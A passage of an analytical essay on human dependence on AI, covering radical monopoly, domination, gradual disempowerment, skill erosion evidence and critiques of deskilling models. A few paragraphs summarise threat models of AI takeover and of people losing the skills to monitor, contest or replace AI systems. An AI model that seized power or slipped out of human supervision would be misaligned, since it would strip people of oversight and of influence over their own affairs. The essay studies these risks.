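The power discussed so far belongs to a single supplier. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described a "radical monopoly," in which people can choose among many competing suppliers but can't do without the type of product they sell.

His best-known example is the car. A driver who dislikes one make can buy another. But as more people drive, shops and jobs move further apart and busy roads make walking unpleasant or dangerous. Eventually even people who would rather walk need a car to get to work. In Emerson's terms, each carmaker has fairly little power over the driver because she can buy from many others, though she has very few alternatives to owning a car.

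Illich also wrote that families in Mexico once buried their dead with little professional help beyond a gravedigger and a priest. Then funeral companies gained control of new cemeteries, and lawmakers began to make the companies' services compulsory. These changes made the companies' funerals hard to avoid, whether or not families preferred them.

Labour activists in nineteenth-century America made much the same complaint about employment. A worker could leave any particular boss, but without land or tools of his own he had to find another. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination, because the worker is unfree even before he chooses an employer.

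Illich's idea of radical monopoly is a good reason not to treat a choice of suppliers as proof of freedom. But the idea is broad enough to include electricity, whose customers can still contest much of what happens to them. It also includes cars, which have greatly helped many people who live far from a hospital. Much depends on whether people who can't leave an arrangement individually can change it together. Residents who need cars, for example, can still vote for bus routes and pavements.

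AI would become a radical monopoly if, for example, all translation agencies came to expect work at a speed nobody could reach without it. A translator might then be able to choose among five excellent AI systems but be unable to earn a living without using one.

### Does AI already dominate people?

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that AI already violates republican liberty. His evidence comes from the algorithms that choose advertisements and social-media posts, not from language models. These algorithms can shape what people do and think for the benefit of the companies that run them, and users have hardly any way to hold those companies accountable. In one of his examples, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements for rings won't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. The man has changed his behavior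 even though nobody has interfered with him.

Hamilton also argues that algorithms give technology executives and foreign groups ways to influence elections, and that national authorities find it hard to hold technology companies accountable because they operate across borders and change their products quickly.

The engagement ring is a weak example. The man avoids the problem with a couple of clicks, and he could also visit a jeweller. Hamilton uses Pettit's definition, which doesn't mention how hard it is to leave. If Lovett is right to include that in the definition, this is very slight domination at most. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination": if domination is an unavoidable part of social life, there is little point in complaining about it.

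The political argument is stronger, because people who quit social media or never used it still have to live under the government that others elect. But it holds only if the algorithms can change a significant number of votes, which researchers dispute.

Hamilton's reasoning applies more to some users of language models than to others. A provider's freedom to change its model or the price gives it little power over someone who chats with the model now and then, because she can try a rival within minutes. That freedom gives the provider much more power over a firm that has built its daily work around the model.

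In *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Hamilton discusses, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms could reduce domination. An official who decides on permits can refuse one because she is hungry or dislikes the applicant. An algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for an official's discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept that this benefit disappears if the algorithm just carries out the will of its creators. If a bank can adjust its lending algorithm as it pleases and customers can't challenge the results, the customers are subject to the bank's power.

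### When nobody is in charge

Pettit and Lovett think that only agents, meaning people or groups that can act together, can dominate. This makes it hard to explain disempowering dependence as domination, because people might lose the ability to monitor, contest or replace AI systems without coming under anyone's power.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis has described warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut workers' hours and dismiss them, usually with no way to appeal. The company still seems to have power over these workers, because it installed the software and could change it at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, mentions this as a possible case of domination without a dominating agent.

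*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a harder case, in which machines produce most of a society's culture. People might come to understand the world largely through networks of AI systems, and become a resource in cultural battles they could barely follow. This is a speculative extreme, but it could happen without anyone planning it or being able to stop it.

Some philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, respond by saying that social structures can dominate people too. Pettit and Lovett's usual answer is that structures only help agents to dominate. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, offers a way around much of this dispute by distinguishing three kinds of disempowerment:

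- **Domination** means that someone has illegitimate power over another. A basketball coach who directs the team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example by losing access to food, shelter or friends.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation.

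People can lose influence without losing their abilities, and they can lose both without a supplier having power over them. Bales imagines a future in which people live well on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humans would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Now suppose that the company behind a housing office's AI system goes bankrupt and the office keeps using the last version to draft its decisions. No supplier can raise the price or change the drafts, but the staff still can't tell whether a draft is right, and the town has lost much of its influence over who gets a home. The office arguably dominates the applicants, though its staff understand the decisions hardly any better than the applicants do.

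People could lose power even when no agent dominates them, because the definitions of incapacitation and disenfranchisement don't require a dominating agent, though the word "domination" may, as some people insist. Bales wrote mainly about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He set aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape, although he counted it as a form of disempowerment. He also noted that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of the systems aiming to.

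Bales does not think that more capable AI automatically takes power away from people. Domination by definition comes at someone else's expense, but a person can become more capable without making anyone else less so. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich while the patients get well. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment through takeover speculative, because it depends on very strong assumptions about how capable AI systems will become and how far their goals will reach.

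Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that dependence necessarily leads to disempowerment, but they think humans could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation. They would call this an existential risk only if people had also lost every realistic way to regain that influence, and a single office that hands over its files falls far short of that condition.

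The remedies differ too. If a provider dominates its customers, a law that lets them challenge its decisions could help a great deal, as it has with electricity. Such a law would not help the housing office with the bankrupt supplier, because there is no longer a supplier to regulate. The office needs people who can read an applicant's file and work out what the decision should be.

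## Does keeping human expertise mark the difference?

Losing the expertise to do a system's work doesn't always make dependence on it disempowering. Hardly anyone who uses electricity could generate it, for example, and that dependence is ordinary. But the housing office does need people who can still decide a case themselves, so perhaps only certain skills need to be kept, or only by certain people.

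When a system takes over a task, people can keep or lose three different skills:

- **Doing the task.** An official reads a file and decides whether the applicant qualifies for a home.
- **Checking the output.** She reads the system's draft and can tell whether it is wrong.
- **Rebuilding the function.** The office can get the work done again without the system, which takes trained staff, written rules, usable records and somebody who knows how they fit together.

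People often have one of these skills without the others. A restaurant critic can tell that a sauce has gone wrong but might be a poor cook. A retired official might judge a single file very well but not know how to organise the handling of 3,000 a month.

Checking is sometimes much easier than doing. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even one that would take them an hour to solve. But to check a housing draft properly, an official has to read the file and form her own view, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save.

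### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short article about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years may be slow and clumsy after a few years of watching a screen. He also has to take over just when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine control. An operator who has been running the plant knows what it has been doing for the past hour and what it will probably do next. Someone who takes over suddenly has to work this out while the alarms are ringing.

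Monitoring the system isn't easy either. Even motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm could monitor the system for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And the company probably installed the system because it controls the plant better than the operator does, so the operator is poorly placed to judge whether it is controlling the plant correctly.

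Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, so they brought skills that the job no longer taught. Their successors would lack them. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or practise on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

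Aviation supports her worry, but it also offers some hope. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Yet flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Regulators require airline pilots to practise regularly in simulators for failures that most of them will never meet in the air.

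Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. An agent can produce plans and results faster than its supervisor can read them, and the supervisor may end up approving whatever it produces. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that prolonged use of AI also weakens the skills that supervision requires. This is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns chatbots or older automation. But it also cites work on experienced programmers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests.

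### The accountants who forgot

People can lose expertise without noticing, as happened at a Finnish accounting firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the firm the pseudonym AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies, which included recording how much value their buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year. A company's accounts and its tax return may treat this loss differently, and small mismatches can build up over several years until they are hard to trace. The written rules gave little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learned by doing the work.

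Until 2008, AccComp's staff did much of the work by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program that calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax authority's own form. The program was an older kind of accounting software, not a language model. The tax authority had often written to query mistakes, but after the change it hardly ever did.

AccComp also took sensible precautions. The program could display the logic behind its figures, and its maker explained each change in the law and offered training. The firm appointed one accountant as the "key user", who took courses and then taught the others.

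The accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One of them, Amy, often stopped listening during the training because the software already handled whatever the trainer was describing. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but only skimmed them before sending them off. When the tax authority had a question, Amy's colleague Mary pasted in the software's suggested answer. Amy and Mary had started at about the time the software arrived, so they had never mastered the harder cases. Sue, who had worked there longer, had once known how to do them.

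Nobody noticed a problem for seven years. In 2015 managers decided to simplify the firm's computing by putting everything on one central system. They didn't realise how much the old program did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The new system had no special functions for this work, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and discovered that they no longer knew how to do the work. Even Sue felt unsure. The key user disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

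The accountants slowly relearned the work by doing it. One found checking the tax figures in a spreadsheet painstaking, but said it gave "clarity" to the whole process. An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes the loss of expertise as latent, meaning that it existed while the program was running but became visible only when the firm switched it off.

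According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still thought the software had been highly beneficial and that complacency had caught his team off guard. He may have been right. Seven years of saved labour could easily be worth an unpleasant period of relearning, although the accountants who had to relearn the work might disagree.

The study covers one firm, whose trouble the researchers came across by chance while studying something else. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, including the program's maker and an accountants' association, but nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. The case therefore can't show how often this happens, but it is much better evidence of how it can happen in a firm that had explanations, training and a designated expert.

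The case also shows the three skills failing to different degrees. The accountants had lost much of their ability to do the work and to check it, so for years they would probably have missed a serious error in the program. But AccComp could still rebuild the function, because the rules were public, other accountants elsewhere knew them, and the staff had enough general training to relearn them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the case to support the broader claim that switching off a system doesn't bring back the skills it displaced, since AccComp's staff regained theirs only by working to do so.

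### What happens when the AI is off?

In many studies of deskilling, people work with an AI system and then take a test without it. The results are fairly worrying, but the studies measure rather different things.

The best-known medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

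If the AI caused that drop, it matters a great deal, because some patients went home with growths that their doctors would have found a few months earlier, before they started using AI. But the study was observational. The two groups contained different patients, the centres had become busier, and there were no comparable centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. They could probably recover from that faster than from a loss of skill. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) argues more generally that taking the AI away shows what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it.

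Randomised experiments deal with that problem by giving the AI to some people and not to others. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of the language model GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that was instructed, based on teachers' advice, to give hints without giving away the answer. A control group had only books and notes.

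During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. When all of them then took an exam without help, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group. The tutor avoided the harm, which suggests that the assistant's design matters as much as its presence. But despite the students' lead in practice, the tutor hadn't taught them noticeably more than a textbook.

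*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with American adults recruited online. Some participants had a chat window with GPT-5, which already had the problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the window disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

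| Task (people in the analysis) | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, replication (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial has the most striking result but the weakest design. To ensure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers removed people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. As Liu and colleagues point out, the AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the replication, they selected people with a short test before anyone had the AI, and the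 gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

Adults don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, but the control group had just spent that time practising and many people in the AI group had not. Participants also received the same payment whether or not they solved anything, so the test measured their willingness to try as well as their skill. In each trial, the gap between the groups in skipping problems was about half as large as the gap in solving them, so some of the lost performance may be due to people giving up.

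Scores also differed by how people used the AI. In the replication, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. This fits the result from the Turkish schools. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who didn't use it may have done better because they already liked fractions.

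Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts even a day. They cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework did worse over a longer period. These experiments are good evidence that people learn less from practice when a machine gives them the answers, but they tell us much less about whether experts lose skills they have used for twenty years. The colonoscopy study and the accounting case address that question more directly, but neither was an experiment.

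### Learning to check the machine's work

A programmer who can no longer write a certain kind of code from memory may not have lost much, because she can look it up. But if she can't tell when the code is wrong, she can't supervise the AI that writes it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) therefore tests people on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not on writing code.

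Their 52 participants, most of them professional or freelance programmers, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant, including one who spent six minutes on a single question.

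The gap was largest on debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they got better at it. People with the assistant ran into fewer errors, so they missed practice that would have helped them find its mistakes later.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven others asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the figures are only a guide to what to test next. But they suggest that a person can use AI heavily and still learn to check its work.

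The study has other limits. It covers at most 35 minutes of learning, and the researchers gave the quiz straight afterwards. It also used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they didn't test this.

Their early pilot studies incidentally found that some people chose to use AI even when they had the chance to practise the skill without it. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions.

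### Skills that nobody misses

Even if AI erodes skills, the loss may not matter. In a story by Plato, a king objects that writing will make people forgetful. Writing probably did weaken people's memories, but few readers would give up books to restore them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people lose nothing important when a skill is truly obsolete, and give cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand as examples. Keeping an old skill also takes time that people could spend learning a new one.

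In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the answer depends on what people lose. He worries most about what he calls constitutive de-skilling, the erosion of capacities such as judgement and imagination that make people who they are. His distinction is a useful guard against treating every lost skill as a disaster, but it concerns what makes a life go well. The housing office's problem is narrower, because its staff could have rich imaginations and excellent judgement in the rest of their lives and still be unable to tell whether a draft was right.

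Delegation can also build new skills. An official who no longer drafts decisions might have time to study patterns across thousands of them and become a better supervisor. Heydari's framework allows for people to get less practice at a task while becoming more competent at supervising it, but he assumes this can happen and presents no evidence that it does. Some older evidence is encouraging. The 2018 paper on AccComp cites one study of business software that found no deskilling, and another in which employees came to know less about the task but more about the system, which partly made up for the loss. The paper suggests that people are more likely to lose knowledge when software takes away their manual work without giving them new mental work. The accountants at AccComp saved a great deal of time, but none of them had to use that time to understand the program.

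A third argument is that we should measure how many cancers the hospital finds, which is what patients care about, rather than unaided skill. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, two radiologists read one group of scans without AI, as usual. In the other group, AI helped detect cancers and decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Heydari reports that the AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.3% and found a similar number of cancers. A follow-up found that the AI arrangement caught a larger share of the cancers present, without more false alarms. If that continues, women who are screened are better off even if their radiologists slowly get worse at reading scans without AI.

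This is a strong argument for using the AI, but a hospital still needs to know whether its results are getting worse. Heydari shows how a common measure, the difference between scores with and without AI, could mislead a hospital that relied on it alone. Suppose radiologists score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and some years later they score 85 with AI and 70 without. The benefit of the AI seems to have grown from 10 points to 15, but patients are getting worse care than before.

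### How many experts are enough?

Perhaps only a few people need to keep the expertise, as with setting broken legs or restarting a national grid. AccComp recovered partly because the wider accounting profession still had the knowledge that its own staff had lost. It is not a serious problem for society if a few dozen accountants forget a difficult procedure.

But a small group of experts can disappear quickly. AccComp had one key user, who left just when the firm needed that person's knowledge. It can also be hard to train new specialists. If AI does all the easy cases, trainees may never handle enough of them to become good at the hard ones, as Amy and Mary found. This problem can go unnoticed for a long time because experienced staff learned before the system arrived.

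It also matters whom the specialists work for. The program's maker probably understood the tax rules better than anyone at AccComp. If nobody outside the maker had understood them, AccComp would have had to ask the maker whether the program was correct. Electricity customers at least have regulators who don't work for the power company. If only the firm that sold AI-drafted housing decisions understood them, society could do very little independent checking, however expert the firm was.

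### The skills needed to keep control

Someone who defends expertise as the mark of ordinary dependence can accept nearly all of this by saying that people can safely lose any skill they don't need in order to monitor, contest or replace the system. This explains why it doesn't matter that few people can light a fire with sticks, and why it still helps to know roughly what 1,994 minus 1,942 should be. It also explains what went wrong at AccComp, where the accountants lost the skills they needed to check the reports they signed.

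Keeping only the skills needed to check an AI system's work doesn't shorten the list of necessary skills as much as it seems to. A person who is out of practice at long division can still check a calculator. But someone checking a housing decision, a medical diagnosis or a complicated tax return often has to do a good part of the task herself. Some people then have to keep practising the work that the organisation bought the system to avoid, and the more a task depends on judgement, the more of it they have to keep doing to check it well.

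But people can sometimes monitor a system without much expertise. The manager of a screening programme may not be able to read a scan, but she can count how many women develop cancer between screenings. She can also slip in old scans with known results to see whether the AI gets them right. These methods work when the correct answer is already known or eventually becomes known. The first can be slow, since a missed tumour may take years to appear. Neither method helps the housing office much, because no later event will prove that one family should have got a flat instead of another. The office could compare its drafts with those of a second AI system, but someone would still have to read the file when the two disagreed.

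Human checking can also make decisions worse. Heydari cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better, a person who overruled it could easily make the result worse. For some narrow tasks, then, an organisation might get more accurate decisions by letting the AI decide and keeping its experts for audits. That could still be ordinary dependence, provided the experts stay skilled enough to notice when the AI is no longer better than they are.

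Having a skill doesn't mean using it, either. Most students with the rigged calculator accepted a wrong answer to a simple subtraction. AccComp's accountants could have opened the explanations at any time in seven years. An official may also see that a draft is wrong but sign it because she has sixty more to finish that day, or because her manager counts each disagreement as a delay. The Dutch families accused of benefit fraud understood their own affairs better than the authorities did, but this helped them little until someone with authority listened.

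So people can keep all the relevant expertise and still be unable to contest or leave a system, and they can lose most of their own expertise without harm if someone independent keeps it for them. Expertise matters most where results don't reveal errors and outsiders can't easily check for them, as in the housing office. The office could have its officials decide a few files each week before they see the drafts, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The officials would stay in practice and the office would find out how often they disagreed with the system, but this would take up some of the time the system had saved.

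## When does lost skill become hard to recover?

A busy housing office will be tempted to stop having its officials decide cases themselves. An official who loses that practice gets slightly worse at deciding cases, so the AI system's drafts look better compared with her own work. She then leaves more cases to the system, which may be sensible each time, but she gets less practice and becomes worse still.

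This feedback loop could turn a small loss of skill into a large one. If the official always delegated the same share of her files, her skill would fall for a while and then level off. If she delegates more as her skill falls, it may keep falling until she has hardly any left. The office could then be unable to replace the system even if it wanted to. In 2026 several groups of researchers described the loop with equations. These help to work out when lost skill would come back, but they can't show that any real office has this loop.

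### One learner, two possible endings

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some herself and hands the rest to an AI. Her skill and the share of tasks she delegates both change over time:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

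The left-hand sides are the speeds at which skill and delegation change over time $t$. The other symbols are:

- $\theta$ is her skill at doing the task alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance.
- $p$ is the share of tasks she delegates, from 0 to 1.
- $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill on the same scale as hers.
- $\Delta$ is the decay strength, or how fast skill fades through delegation compared with how fast practice builds it.
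- $\kappa$ is how quickly she changes her habits.

In the first equation, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is what she learns from the tasks she does herself. It is largest for someone who does everything herself and still has a lot to learn. The term $\Delta p\,\theta$ is what she forgets because of the tasks she hands over. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. In the second equation, the squared terms measure how badly she and the AI perform on average. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse.

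Suppose first that an employer fixes the share of work she delegates. Only the first equation then matters, and her skill settles where learning and forgetting cancel out, at $(1-p)/(1-p+\Delta p)$. With a decay strength of 2, this gives:

| Share of tasks delegated | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.11 |

A novice and a master who each delegated half their work would both end up at a skill level of 0.33, because their starting level makes no difference. The master would have lost a lot of skill, but it would rise again if her employer lowered the share of work she delegated.

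If the learner decides for herself how much to delegate, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. Between them is a saddle point, an equilibrium that even a tiny change can upset. If her skill falls slightly below that point, the AI looks better by comparison, so she delegates more and her skill falls further.

At the saddle point, her skill equals the AI's, and she delegates a share of $(1-\theta_a)/(1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a)$. With a decay strength of 2, that share is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 for an AI skill of 0.5 and 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6) = 0.11 for an AI skill of 0.8.

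A line through the saddle point separates learners who end up skilled from those who don't. For each starting skill, it gives the largest share of work a learner can delegate at first without eventually losing her skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this limit never falls as starting skill rises, and that it shrinks to zero for a complete beginner. When the AI's skill is 0.5, the limit is therefore at most 33% for learners who start out less skilled than the AI and at least 33% for those who start out more skilled.

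A better AI lowers these limits. Someone with a skill of 0.6 who delegates a quarter of her work is safe with the weaker AI, because her limit is at least 33%. With the stronger AI her limit is at most 11%, so she would lose the skill by delegating that much. An expert with a skill of 0.9 could safely start by delegating a tenth of her work to the stronger AI, but she too would lose her skill if she started by delegating nearly everything.

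A beginner can be on course to lose skill even while she is still improving. With a habit speed $\kappa$ of 3, which the paper uses for its graphs, a learner who starts with a skill of 0.2 and initially delegates 30% of her tasks to the weaker AI first improves to about 0.25. But her delegation rises faster, and by the time it passes 60% her skill has started to fall. If she had started by delegating 5%, her delegation would have peaked at just under 20%, and she would have overtaken the AI and gone back to doing the work herself. With the stronger AI, she would lose skill even if she started by delegating 5%.

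### How much the trap depends on the assumptions

Real people rarely do everything or nothing themselves. The learner can end up with no skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model partly because they assume she gets nothing from reading the AI's answers. They also try a version in which she does learn from the answers. If that learning is as strong as the forgetting, there are still two outcomes, but the lower one rises from no skill to half the AI's skill.

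They also prove that a learner who uses AI eventually does worse than she would have done without it, even if she does better at first. This result depends on the generous assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If people's skill at some task levels off below the AI's, a learner who delegates could keep producing better work than she would alone. She would still be unable to tell when the AI had got worse, but the model doesn't measure that.

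The trap also lasts only while the AI is available. Without it, delegation drops to zero and skill climbs back towards 1 from any starting point above zero. How much the trap matters therefore depends partly on how often people will have to manage without AI. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) work out when a person should turn down an AI she is free to use. Their answer depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often the AI is available. She should use the AI whenever she can for some tasks and never for others.

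### A collapse at 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make bolder claims from a similar model. They argue that human skill collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level, and that the loss is then close to irreversible. Their equations are:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

Here $H$ is human skill, $D$ is delegation and $K$ is the AI's capability, all from 0 to 1. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and $\gamma$ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves. The last term represents peer pressure. People delegate more when average delegation, $\bar{D}$, is higher, and $\delta$ sets how much more. $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill even when their skill has fallen to zero.

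Park and colleagues used these rules to simulate 100 people over 200 steps, starting with a skill of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1. In one step out of twenty, on average, the AI was unavailable and everyone had to work alone. They repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability:

| AI capability | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
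| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply at around 0.85, the paper's "critical threshold". Its title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

In the equations alone, a fully skilled society can stay skilled at any AI capability below 1. The collapse at 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where chance pushes some people over the dividing line. Starting skill may also contribute, since the simulated people begin at 0.8, which is above an AI at 0.75 and below one at 0.90. When Park and colleagues varied peer pressure and the speeds of learning and forgetting, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. But they also found that starting skill alone could decide whether people kept their abilities.

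The paper's simulation doesn't support the claim in its introduction that requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI preserves most of their capability. With AI at 0.90, the rule raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% increase but still less than half of what people started with. Even a 40% rule raises it only to 0.528. Regular practice probably helps, but on these figures one day a week without AI would still leave people badly out of practice.

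### What the school scores can test

The main evidence for the model comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted their skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They had no data on how much pupils delegated, so they used each country's internet adoption instead. The fitted equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in the scores.

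This is much weaker support than it sounds. A teenager with a phone might be copying her homework, watching football or taking a free algebra course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the scores contain almost no evidence about AI. Much of the variation also comes from lasting differences between countries. Finland scored far above Indonesia throughout, and any model that started each country at its own level would reproduce that gap, whatever it assumed about forgetting.

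The bigger problem is that the scores test only the first equation. The supposed collapse depends on the second, in which people delegate more as their skill falls, but the researchers supplied the delegation figures themselves instead of calculating them from that equation. They also adjusted the forgetting speed to match a single result from each of four fields, including the Turkish schools and the Polish colonoscopy centres, but one adjustable number can always match one result. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence doesn't yet support the threshold, and call it a hypothesis.

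The paper nevertheless estimates which side of the line real AI is on by dividing AI scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the American bar exam) by the scores of human experts. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4 averages 0.86, which would mean that AI crossed the line in March 2023. But an AI system that matches doctors on a written exam can't necessarily do a doctor's job. The result also depends on which estimate of GPT-4's bar exam performance is used. A lower one, which the paper mentions, brings GPT-4's average down to 0.83, below the line. And since the paper's model gives no date for the collapse, the fact that doctors and lawyers could still do their jobs in 2026 doesn't tell us much about whether the model is right.

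Park and colleagues say calculators are safe because they have a narrow scope and replace only arithmetic. This explanation is sensible, but neither of their printed equations has a term for scope.

### How long would recovery take?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries" of practice to recover. Their equation gives a very different answer. If the AI disappears, delegation is zero and the skill equation becomes

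$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)$$

The time that skill takes to climb from 0 to 0.5 is then

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{0.5}\frac{dH}{(H+0.01)(1-H)} = \frac{\ln 102}{1.01\,\alpha} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

The paper instead gives a timescale of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. At its usual learning speed of 0.05, that is 2,000 units of time, while the equation gives about 92. The paper's timescale is too long because it is based on skill growing at its slow initial rate throughout, whereas in this model people learn faster as they get better. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for a climb from 0.01 to 0.5.

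The slower learning speed from the school scores, 0.013, does not support the claim, because forgetting is also slow in the same fit, at 0.004. If the unit is a year, recovery from nothing would take about 350 years, but a country would lose only about 4% of its skill in a decade of complete delegation, and it would need about eight years without AI to get that back.

So the model doesn't support the claim that lost skill is almost impossible to recover once the AI has gone. It does support a milder worry, that people stay dependent because the AI is still there and they keep choosing it. Losing the AI suddenly would also do harm, because more than half of the recovery time is spent climbing from 0 to 0.1, and a hospital would have to keep treating patients while its doctors relearned medicine.

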